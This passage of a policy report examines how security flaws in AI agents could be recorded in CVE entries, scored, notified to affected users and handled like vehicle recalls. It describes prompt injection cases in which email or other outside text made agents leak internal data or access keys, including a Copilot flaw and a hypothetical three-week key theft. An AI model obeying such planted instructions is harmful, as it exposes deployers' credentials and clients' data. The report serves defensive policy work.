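| Cause | The standard class for prompt injection | Possibly another class, because the instructions came from a stranger's email |
| Remedy | Install 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2 | Nothing to install; perhaps disconnect a tool |
| Likelihood of success | No field | No field, although the rate may differ between models |
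| Other affected products | None listed | Perhaps rival agents, each with its own record or none |

The rules partly solve the version problem by allowing a record to identify a product by dates. "Affected from 3 March to 19 April" would show a customer which period to investigate. But the dates are useful only if they mark every relevant change. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Each of these can change while the product's name stays the same, and if the agent is hosted, a scanner on the customer's network can't detect any of them.

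The cause is harder to record when a flaw comes from how a product's parts interact. In the Comment and Control attack, the model obeyed a stranger's text and the tools gave it access to secret keys. CVE rules count conditions as one vulnerability if they produce a flaw only in combination, so such a case can get a single identifier, but classifying it is less straightforward. According to CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail*, the standard class for prompt injection may be wrong when the prompt includes material from an outside source that the product should not have trusted, which is how most attacks on agents work. Two vendors could therefore classify the same attack differently, and a customer searching for one class would miss records filed under the other.

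The CVE system also has trouble with flaws that depend on one another across several products. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys said that records should better show how flaws combine into an attack. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot, launched in April, that could help. It lets suppliers add information about their own products to the record for a component they use. If a flaw in a model had a CVE, the maker of a harness could state in the same record whether its agent was affected. A technique that works on several unrelated models would normally have a separate CVE for each model, and those records would still need links to one another.

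### CVEs for hosted services

For years the CVE list largely left out flaws in cloud services. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, traced this to a rule that admitted only flaws in products under the customer's control. Providers also usually didn't disclose a flaw if customers had nothing to install.

The CVE Program changed its rules in May 2024. Potential for significant harm is now enough reason to publish, whether or not customers have to act, and a CNA may not refuse an identifier merely because the product runs in the cloud. The following month, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to do. It added a filter for customers who would not want these extra records, and a tag marks flaws that exist only in hosted services. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to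 Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud adopted the same policy.

The CVE system already covers some prompt injection flaws in hosted agents. In June 2025 Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. Researchers at Aim Labs had found the flaw and shown that a single email could make the assistant leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers when it issued the CVE.

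However, both companies limited the promise to critical flaws, and each rates the severity of its own flaws. A hospital deciding whether to connect an agent to patient records would also want to know about a series of serious but non-critical flaws. A legal duty could set a lower threshold with little added burden, because customers can filter out records that require no action.

### Severity scores for agents

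CVSS has no field for how often an attack works. The closest is attack complexity, which has only two values, low and high. For example, if a flaw lets a remote attacker read confidential data without logging in or needing anyone's help, CVSS 3.1 scores it 7.5 when complexity is low and 5.9 when it is high. For such a flaw, an attack that always works and one that works once in a thousand attempts can therefore differ by at most 1.6 points.

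Researchers have proposed scores that reflect how agents behave. *SkillVetBench* (2026) tests skills, add-on packages that teach an agent new tasks, and compares their CVSS scores with five agent-specific ratings from 0 to 3. Skills that exposed data had a mean CVSS score of 1.84 out of 10, although an AI judge considered them suspicious. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains that such gaps arise because CVSS scores are based only on fixed characteristics of the code, and so miss how easily someone can hijack a skill with instructions.

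One of the new ratings, for how easily a skill can be hijacked, separates risky skills from harmless ones but hardly helps a security team decide which risky skill to deal with first. It averages between 2.00 and 2.19 in all seven categories of risky skill, against 0.86 for harmless ones. Under CVSS, the same seven categories range from 1.84 to 4.54.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead grades the worst action recorded in the log of an attack, on a scale from 0 to 6. An agent that carries out only the user's request gets 0, while one that sends data to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it gets 6. On a standard test of agents, the scale showed that a defence with an attack success rate of zero still let the agent take an action outside its permitted scope. AI judges largely reproduced the grades but tended to overlook chains of escalating actions, so the grades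 still need to be calculated from logs.

This scale is the more promising basis for a public record because it rests on observed actions. It doesn't measure likelihood, so a record should also give the success rate. The two figures should be separate, as in "3 successes in 1,000 attempts, worst action grade 6", because the grades are ranks and multiplying them by a rate would be meaningless. The record should also list the tools the agent had during the test, since an agent without access to email can't leak anything by email.

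### Separate records for AI flaws

Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI form already has fields for much of what a CVE record lacks, including how common a flaw is, statistical evidence, and separate ratings of the harm to individuals and to society. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and can convert a report into CVE-compatible fields. But their sample report lists a flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" without giving a rate, so having the field does not guarantee a useful answer. FLARE-AI delivers reports to developers and databases but keeps none by default, and customers can't search it as a public list. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repair.

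Some critics think extra fields will not be enough. *Policy Pulse* argues that existing disclosure templates assume clear steps that produce the same result every time, whereas an attack on an agent may take several turns and work only sometimes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls for substantial changes to incident reports so that they record what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it delegated, and how agents communicated with each other. These details could show where a break-in began, but they describe one event at one organisation and would mostly be out of place in a public record about a product.

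*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection, that some weaknesses are a lasting mismatch between what an agent's task requires and what its access allows. Suppose a company's code-review agent only needs to read files but holds a key that can publish software. The vendor's code may contain no fault, so there is nothing to assign a CVE to. The paper proposes a record of the agent's task, what it could do, who must correct the mismatch and by when, and what would prove the correction. The deployer would have to keep this record, and keep it private, because it would show an attacker which agent to target.

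The critics are right about what CVE records leave out, but a rival public list would have to attract vendors, researchers and scanner makers from scratch. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, shows how hard that is. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries in it, 13 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years. Extending CVE records is more practical, and the frontier AI pilot recommends that they include the configuration and deployment conditions an attack needs.

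Wider reform may take some time. More than 700 people registered for the CVE Program's July forum, and the discussion produced no clear consensus on how far to change the programme. A disclosure law therefore shouldn't apply only to flaws that have a CVE. If it did, a vendor could often avoid disclosing a flaw, at least while it was secret, by declining to assign a CVE. The law could instead require an advisory for any flaw that meets the law's own definition, and a CVE whenever the programme's rules allow one.

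## Notifying affected users

When a vendor publishes an advisory, customers have to find it and work out whether it concerns them. A notice goes directly to identified people, like the letter to owners in a vehicle recall. It explains what is wrong, whether the flaw exposed the recipient, and what the recipient should do. To send one, the vendor needs contact details for each person and some knowledge of what that person's agent did. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes how reliable contacts have become harder to find as vulnerable systems and their owners have grown more numerous and varied.

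Researchers have tested security notices for more than a decade, mostly by scanning the internet for faulty systems and writing to the owners. Hardly any of this work concerns agents. The senders were usually strangers to the recipients, so a vendor writing to its own customers should get a better response.

### Trials of security notices

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include its private keys. Three weeks after the flaw became public in April 2014, Zakir Durumeric and other researchers looked up contacts for the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They emailed a random half on 28 April and the rest on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8% of the operators not yet emailed. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations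 at Scale*, describe this as a 47% increase in patching but caution that the result may not apply to less well-known flaws.

Seventeen operators answered a survey, and all of them had known about Heartbleed before the email. Most often, their servers were still vulnerable because they had overlooked them or did not control them directly. The email probably helped because it listed the servers. A company's security team may similarly know about a flaw in a coding agent without knowing that a branch office runs the affected version.

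*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared different messages and recipients for notices about three kinds of fault: industrial control systems open to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. Notifying network operators directly worked best. Two days after the firewall notices went out, 9.8% of the operators who had received a detailed email had fixed something, compared with 3.1% when the researchers told national response teams instead. When they asked the American response team to pass the warning on, the figure was 1.4%, about the same as with no notice.

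Recipients who acted did so quickly. From the fifth day on, operators who had received the firewall notice made repairs no faster than those who had not, and a second email a month later had no measurable effect. When the email only linked to the details, about one recipient in six followed the link. A vendor should therefore put the instructions in its first message. Even then, it should not expect most operators to act, because at most 18% did in the best of these trials.

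Some later trials had better results. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) studied 4,754 German websites whose visitor-tracking settings broke data protection law. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) reports on notices to companies hosting PDFs that lure people to harmful sites.

| Fault | Repaired after a notice | Repaired without one |
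|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, after eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| Unlawful website setting | 56.6% | 9.2% |
| Clickbait PDFs | 29.6% | 6.1% |

The rows are not comparable because the trials ran for different periods and counted repairs differently. Maass and colleagues also had an unusually easy case, because the owners only had to change a setting and German law requires almost every website to publish its contact details.

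Repair rates varied widely with the sender, the medium and the argument. Letters from a university law group about legal compliance led to repairs in 76.3% of cases, compared with 33.9% for emails from computer scientists about privacy. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) likewise reports repair rates up to 25 percentage points higher for letters than for emails. Letters are too slow when a key has been stolen, but a vendor could phone the customers at greatest risk. Legal warnings help less reliably. *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications* (2023) reports that notices about privacy law led to fewer repairs than notices about exposed code, partly because recipients did not know whether the law applied to them.

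Many notices never reach anyone. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) found that only 5.8% of 35,832 reports reached their recipients, although website owners who read one fixed the problem about 40% of the time. Hennig, Veit and colleagues interviewed 42 website owners who had received a notice and done nothing, and found that many had overlooked it or mistaken it for spam.

A vendor can avoid some of this by notifying customers through accounts they already have. Zeng and colleagues compared university emails with messages that Google sent to website owners who had signed up for its alerts. Recipients rated Google's messages as more trustworthy (5.3 out of 7, against 4.3 for the university emails), and several recipients of the university emails suspected phishing. But only 65 people answered the survey, and the direct comparison of repairs showed no clear difference between the channels. Changing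 the wording made no detectable difference either.

Google's records of 760,935 website hijackings in 2014 and 2015 are stronger evidence for direct messages. More than 75% of sites recovered when Google could message the owner directly, compared with 43.4% when it only placed a warning in search results. The owners who had signed up for messages were probably already more careful, so the messages explain only part of the difference.

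### Damage that outlasts the fix

Notifying users can matter even after every copy of a product has the fix. Only 10% of the sites known to have been vulnerable to Heartbleed replaced their certificates, the files used to verify a site's identity. Of those, 14% kept the same private key, which an attacker might already have had.

The closest parallel to notifying users of a leaky agent is a trial that notified owners of exposed access keys. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys to services such as Amazon's cloud, GitHub and OpenAI. They wrote to the owners, then checked daily whether the keys were still visible and still worked. After two weeks, the number of visible keys had fallen by half, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%. After 172 days, the number of working keys had fallen by 44%.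 The trial had no control group, though owners had previously been removing only about 10% of keys a month.

Deleting a key from a page does not disable copies that people have already made. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners thought deletion was enough, while others used one key for several purposes and could not easily cancel it. Of the 53 recipients who acknowledged the problem, 39 had not known about it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that researchers notified 368 developers of AI apps about attacks that reveal an app's hidden instructions. One of them, the maker of a popular travel planner, then cancelled a mapping key that those instructions contained.

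An agent under an attacker's control may also leave behind a forwarding rule in a mailbox, inserted code in a project or the attacker's instructions in its own memory. Customers who don't know about the attack have no reason to look for such changes, and even people who clean up after a break-in often miss them. In the Google data, attackers hijacked more than 12% of the recovered sites again within 30 days.

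### Evidence from breach-notification laws

Every American state requires companies to tell people when their personal data may have leaked. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. It uses Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009 and relies on differences in when states adopted the laws. The same researchers had earlier found a reduction of 2% with data up to 2007, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

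*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether data breach notification laws work "far from settled". Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* presents research that separates the laws by design, since some also require reports to regulators and some let firms skip notification when they consider harm unlikely. The laws differ enough that their average effect is a poor guide to the effect of any one law.

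The 6.1% could also reflect both people protecting themselves after a notice and companies improving their security to avoid having to send one, so it doesn't show how much the letters themselves achieved. Notices about agents could do more good per message, because a company can cancel an access key in minutes, whereas a person cannot easily replace a Social Security number. But Demir and colleagues' results suggest that most recipients won't cancel the key within two weeks.

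### Who the user is

The word "user" can cover several parties when the product is an agent. Suppose an accounting firm uses a hosted agent to read incoming email and file documents. The firm is the deployer, an accountant runs the agent, and the documents concern clients who may never have heard of the vendor.

The vendor should tell the firm first, because the firm holds the keys and can check its own systems. The firm should then tell its staff and clients, because the vendor doesn't know who they are. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, offer some support for choosing recipients by what they control. They notified websites, advertising networks and advertisers about low-quality sites that pass off their advertising space as a reputable site's. Notices to the networks, which connect the other two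 groups, worked best, and 81.6% of the networks notified acted.

Relying on an intermediary is risky, though. The American response team in Li and colleagues' trial apparently passed nothing on, and a deployer such as an accounting firm has a reason not to tell clients that it exposed their payroll. A law could require the deployer to confirm within a set time that it has informed the people affected.

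How well a vendor can reach the deployer depends on how the deployer got the agent:

| How the customer gets the agent | Whether the vendor knows the customer | What the vendor can tell about exposure | Practical channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with an account | Yes | Often a good deal, if it keeps logs | Account message and email |
| Installed, with an account | Yes | Only part, since the agent acts on the customer's machine | The same, plus a message when the agent starts |
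| Through a cloud provider or inside another product | Often not | Depends on which company keeps the logs | The company that holds the account |
| Open-source download, no account | No | Usually nothing | A message inside the program, and a public advisory |

The makers of an open-source agent could have the program check for security messages each time it starts. They would not need to collect users' names, and the messages would also reach customers on pinned versions because they are separate from updates. The messages would not reach machines that block the connection, and they could list only the versions and dates to worry about.

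To identify exposed customers, a vendor needs records of what its agents read and where they sent data, but those records would also be valuable to an attacker. Some customers may reasonably insist that the vendor keep none. As a middle ground, the vendor could store the time, tool and destination of each action for a limited period, without the content.

### A three-week leak of access keys

Suppose the accounting firm's agent had a flaw from 2 to 23 March. Instructions hidden in an email could make the agent send an outsider the key to the firm's document store. The vendor fixed the flaw on its own servers on 23 March, so the firm has nothing to install.

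| | Accounting firm | Accountant | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Vendor | Firm | Firm |
| Exposure | Which key the agent held, when it handled outside email, and whether the logs confirm a theft, rule it out or leave it open | Which of their sessions fell in the period | Whether the store held their documents, which ones, and whether anyone opened them |
| Action | Create a new key, move the firm's programs to it and cancel the old one; search the store's access records | Reconnect the agent; report any messages or file changes they don't recognise | Check any request to change bank details by phone; watch the accounts concerned |
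| Follow-up | A technical contact at the vendor, and a date for the next update | The firm's security team | A named person at the firm |

A stolen key works until somebody cancels it, so if the firm cancels the key on 27 March, it has to check the access records up to that day, not just to 23 March. A notice that gave only the dates of the flaw would lead the firm to miss the last four days. If the records confirm a theft, the firm should cancel the key at once, even if some of its programs stop working.

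The vendor also has to decide whom to notify. Suppose 4,000 customers had connected a document store, and from its logs the vendor can rule out key theft for 3,700 of them and confirm it for 20, leaving 280 uncertain. If the vendor emails all 4,000, one recipient in 200 will have had a confirmed theft, compared with one in 15 if it emails only the 300 confirmed and uncertain cases.

If the vendor only emailed the 20 customers whose keys were stolen, about 15 of the keys would still work two weeks later, at the rate Demir and colleagues observed. The vendor should also phone those customers and alert the companies that issued the keys. Some cloud providers already disable keys automatically when they find them in public.

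### Objections to a duty to notify

People stop reading warnings that rarely concern them. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) reports that services contribute to this fatigue when they send an alert for nearly every login. Fatigue may also explain why none of the notices Li and colleagues sent had a significant effect on the servers used for traffic floods, whose operators had already received many warnings. A duty to notify every customer of every flaw would therefore make the important notices less effective.

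Vendors could tier their notices by the evidence that a customer was affected. A confirmed theft would justify a phone call, and a possible theft would justify an email with a deadline for acting. Customers who were unaffected according to the logs would get only an entry on their account page. The vendor would need to show a regulator how it sorted customers, because it could otherwise avoid embarrassment by classifying too many as unaffected.

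Machine-readable notices could spare people some of the reading. If a notice listed the product, dates, affected accounts and IDs of affected keys in a standard form, a company's own software could find each key and cancel it or alert the right person. The CRA requires vendors to inform affected users, but *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues) notes that it sets no strict deadline or format for doing so. Vendors should sign these notices, and ordinary software should process them rather than an agent reading them from an inbox, because an attacker could send the agent a fake notice containing their own instructions. People face a similar risk from phishing, so an email should ask them to log in as usual instead of giving them a link.

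Another objection is that notices help attackers, but a notice, like an advisory, can leave out how the attack works, probably without hurting the recipient. Li and colleagues had somewhat more success with detailed messages, though the difference was not statistically significant, and those messages explained how to find and repair the fault. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* found that detailed descriptions of possible attacks can reduce repairs.

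Notifying people is sometimes of little use because they can do nothing in response. An accountant doesn't need an urgent email if their employer has already replaced the exposed key, and a client whose documents were never in the affected store doesn't need to be notified at all. The case for notifying deployers is stronger, because they can almost always cancel a key, disconnect a tool or check what the agent did. A sensible duty would require vendors to notify customers within days if the vendor has confirmed their exposure or cannot rule it out. A vendor with missing logs should be treated as unable to rule out exposure, because otherwise it could avoid the duty by keeping no records.

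## Recalls of cars and other products, and what they achieve

A notice leaves the repair to the person who receives it. In an American vehicle recall, the maker must also repair the fault free of charge, and a regulator checks its progress. The results of thousands of recalls show fairly well how many cars are repaired, but they show much less about how much safer the repairs make them.

### The four elements of a vehicle recall

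Makers start most recalls on their own. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), 997 recalls in 2025 covered 31.3 million vehicles, tyres, child seats and other items. The agency had no influence on 874 of these recalls. The 123 that it did influence covered half of the items.

NHTSA looks for defects in owners' complaints and needs no minimum number of them to open an investigation, according to its *Vehicle Recalls*. Anyone can also petition for an investigation. In a petition covered by NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding near schools and gave three links to videos as evidence. An investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation and may proceed to a fuller engineering analysis. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and the maker still refuses to act, a panel considers whether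 to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

Once a maker decides that a safety defect exists, it has to do four things. Most of the details in this table come from NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

| Element | What the maker must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Declared defect | File a public report that identifies the product, the safety problem and the planned remedy | Within five working days of its decision |
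| Notice | Write to owners by first-class mail | Within 60 days of the report, with a second letter later if the remedy is not ready |
| Free remedy | Repair the fault, replace the product or refund the owner | When the parts or software are ready |
| Supervision | Tell NHTSA how many products have received the remedy | Every quarter for two years, then once a year for three |

NHTSA can supervise a recall only once a defect has been declared, and without supervision a maker could write to owners and then never obtain the parts for the repair. Software vendors already voluntarily declare flaws in advisories and supply remedies as updates, but usually nobody outside the company checks how many customers have installed an update or whether it works.

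NHTSA explains that owners are entitled to the free remedy even if they never received a letter, unless the car was first sold more than 15 years before the recall. The agency can also fine makers that hide defects or repair them too slowly, according to Consumer Reports. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million, mainly for taking too long to recall cars with faulty rear-view cameras. Makers can also be fined for not answering the agency's questions. Actual Infodrops' *Tesla company key developments and reporting through Feb 28 2026* (2026) cites a CNBC report that NHTSA threatened Tesla with fines of up to $135.8 million if the company did not supply information about a recall on time.

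### How many products receive the remedy

The completion rate is the share of recalled products that have received the remedy, excluding products that have been scrapped, exported or stolen, or that the maker cannot reach. If a maker recalls 100,000 cars, 10,000 of them have been scrapped, and dealers repair 63,000, the completion rate is 63,000 out of 90,000, or 70%. Cars that a dealer inspected and found to be sound also count as remedied. NHTSA gets the figures from makers and has few ways to verify them.

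For recalls that began in 2024, cars and other vehicles had an average completion rate of 73.4%, the highest in the 11 years that NHTSA reports. Other products did much worse:

| Product | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 61.5% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 73.4% |
| Child seats | 7.9% | 9.7% | 20.6% | 57.3% |
| Other equipment | 19.7% | 39.7% | 27.1% | 25.4% |
| Tyres | 8.6% | 5.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% |

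NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to state vehicle registration, which lets makers find the owners. Like tyre owners, people who download an agent without an account are harder to find than car owners.

Repair rates are also much lower in recalls of older vehicles. In recalls from 2018 to 2022, dealers had repaired 84.1% of light vehicles after five quarters if the oldest vehicle in the recall was no more than three years old, 62.6% if it was four to nine years old, and 34.2% if it was older. New cars return to dealers for warranty work, while older cars change hands, and recall letters sometimes don't reach second or third owners, according to another Consumer Reports guide. In 2011 the US government's audit office, GAO, recommended that NHTSA seek authority to warn people about to buy a used car with an open recall.

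Delay also seems to reduce the share of vehicles repaired. About 67% of vehicles received the repair when the remedy was available within 60 days, compared with about 45% when it took a year. NHTSA suspects that owners who ask for a repair and can't get one may lose interest. Large recalls are more likely to be delayed. From 2021 to 2025, makers had a remedy ready within two months for 79% of vehicle recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of recalled vehicles.

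The Takata recall combined all these difficulties and shows that repairs may be slow even for a deadly defect if owners are hard to find and parts are scarce. Takata's airbags could explode and spray metal fragments at occupants, and they killed at least 28 people in the United States. Carmakers had to replace about 67 million of them, some in 20-year-old cars, and there were not enough parts. Mercedes-Benz had repaired 12.2% of its Takata cars after five quarters, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. NHTSA had to take over the distribution of parts and give priority to the oldest cars and to those in hot, humid places, where the danger was greatest. Completion rates improved considerably after 2018, with help from repair incentives and more outreach.

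### Effects on accidents

Recalls are meant to prevent accidents, but completion rates only count repairs. Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?*, combined drivers' accident records with recall data for each car model. They estimated that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. Models with higher completion rates also had fewer accidents in the following years, which is consistent with the repairs having caused the reduction.

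These estimates are surprisingly large, given that investigators in NHTSA's 2005–2007 crash survey named the vehicle as the critical reason in only about 2% of crashes. Investigators may have missed some defects, but part of the estimated effect could also come from drivers taking more care after a recall, or from makers improving a troubled model in other ways.

Later research looked at how to get more recalled cars repaired. The American Marketing Association's *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) describes a study of NHTSA's online campaign "Safe Cars Save Lives". In its first year, the campaign led to an average of 20,712 additional repairs per recall, excluding airbag recalls, where the effect was greater. The study measured repairs and relied on earlier work for the claim that more repairs mean fewer accidents.

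Sceptics argue that recalls are an expensive way to improve safety because drivers cause most crashes. A 2009 Cato Institute article put the annual cost to carmakers in the United States at well over $12 billion, although that figure includes warranty work. The argument is weaker for agents, because users are less able than drivers to avoid harm from an imperfect product by being careful. They can do little, for example, about instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email.

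These figures leave out the time lost before a recall starts. General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, about a decade after some of its engineers learned of the problem. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2015 that NHTSA's poor handling of data had weakened its ability to spot such defects. A second audit, in 2023, found that the agency's defects office was missing its own time targets for investigations.

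### Consumer products and pacemakers

Far fewer owners respond to recalls of ordinary household products. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator for such goods, reported that recalls corrected about 65% of the affected items overall but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Most of the corrected items were still in stock at shops and distributors. People who buy a cheap lamp with cash leave no address for a recall notice, and many would rather throw the lamp away than post it back.

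A low completion rate can be reasonable when the fix carries its own risk, as in a 2017 security recall of pacemakers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new software for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States because an attacker within radio range could have changed their settings or drained their batteries. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Based on earlier updates, Abbott expected 0.003% of devices to stop working altogether and 0.161% to keep the old software after an incomplete installation. At those rates, if every patient had accepted the update, about 14 pacemakers would have failed and about 750 would have remained vulnerable.

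The FDA knew of no attack on a patient and advised people to discuss the update with their doctor at their next regular visit. A frail patient who depended on the device for every heartbeat could sensibly decline the update. A regulator judging the recall only by its completion rate would have counted that decision as a failure.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Software recalls of cars are a closer precedent for agents. In 2025, carmakers used remote updates for at least part of the remedy in recalls covering 4.4 million vehicles, about 15% of vehicles recalled that year. A remote update doesn't require a visit to a garage, so completion rates can be very high.

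The best-documented example is Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA began investigating it on 13 August 2021, according to Teslarati, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, some from 2012.

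As a remedy, Tesla made the warnings larger on some models. It checked drivers' attention more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. It suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. It also offered a setting that switched Autopilot on with one pull of the lever instead of two. With that setting, accidentally overriding the steering also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver could tell that Autopilot was no longer steering.

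By the first progress report, 1,821,966 cars (89.7%) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives a total of 2,007,492 (98.8%), a far higher completion rate than any ordinary recall of cars this old.

NHTSA nevertheless opened a second inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the agency's other concerns. In a preliminary test with the cabin camera covered, engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change it even while driving. Tesla had also altered one of the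 new attention checks after releasing it. The 98.8% therefore includes cars whose owners never turned on one part of the remedy, and it doesn't show whether the other parts later changed.

Two million cars cover so many miles that twenty crashes could happen even if the remedy worked. NHTSA needed to compare crash rates, so it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software. It also asked whether Tesla had ever predicted what percentage of crashes each change would prevent. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

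Other software recalls have been easier to judge. Tesla updated cars that might not detect an unlatched bonnet, and 99.3% had the new software by July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). In June 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry into failing power steering in about 376,000 Teslas because a recall had fixed the fault, as IT之家's *美国结束37.6万辆特斯拉转向调查，召回后问题解决* (2026) reports. An engineer can test whether a car detects an unlatched bonnet. It is much harder to establish whether a warning keeps a driver attentive, or whether new training keeps an agent from following a stranger's instructions.

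### The robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis resemble hosted agents even more closely, because the company that writes the software also owns and updates every vehicle. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so a robotaxi that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

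Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November, about eight weeks after the first known incident. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company by email whether it planned to file a recall for its fix. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to file one. By then the completion rate was already 100%, and Waymo had no other owners to notify because it owned all the vehicles.

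The recall added no repairs, but it created a public record of the fault, its cause and the date by which Waymo said it was fixed, so others could check the claim. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, began examining further incidents from January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (The Machine Record) reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025.

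That fact is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. If the fix had prevented three quarters of the incidents that would otherwise have followed it, and the amount of driving had stayed the same, about 60% of all the incidents would still have come after it. The later incidents do show that the fix was incomplete, but to measure how much it helped, NHTSA would need to know how often the robotaxis met a stopped school bus in each period.

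Waymo filed several more recalls in 2026. In May it reported that its vehicles might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but fail to stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no permanent remedy yet, so it had restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA accepted the filing but asked Waymo for the missing description of a remedy. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways, and it again temporarily limited where they could drive while it worked on a repair, according to NHTSA.

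In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing three vehicles that had driven into construction zones. Days later Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles and concerned closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway*, an update for the hand signals was already in place, but Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed lanes. Agent vendors could similarly use temporary limits for prompt injection, which has no complete fix.

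### Completion rate times effectiveness

A simple formula shows what changes when the product is software that the vendor controls. If every copy carries the same risk, then

risk removed = completion rate × effectiveness of the remedy.

| Example | Completion rate | Effectiveness | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car recall with a good repair | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Hosted agent with a partial mitigation | 100% | 60% | 60% |
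| Installed agent with a complete fix | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Tyre recall with a perfect replacement | 12% | 100% | 12% |

The effectiveness figures and the completion rates for agents are invented. In this example, the vendor of the hosted agent reaches every customer but removes slightly less risk than the carmaker. If the carmaker found enough owners to raise its completion rate by ten percentage points, it would remove another nine points of risk. The vendor already reaches everyone, so it can remove more risk only by making its mitigation more effective. A regulator that collected only completion rates would therefore learn almost nothing about the remaining risk.

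The assumption that all cars are equally risky often fails. Suppose the 30% of cars that go unrepaired are twice as dangerous as the others, as old Takata cars in humid states might be. The recall then removes about 48% of the total risk instead of 63%. For agents, the users who don't update may be companies that have pinned an old version because important systems depend on it, and an attacker would gain most from breaking into those systems.

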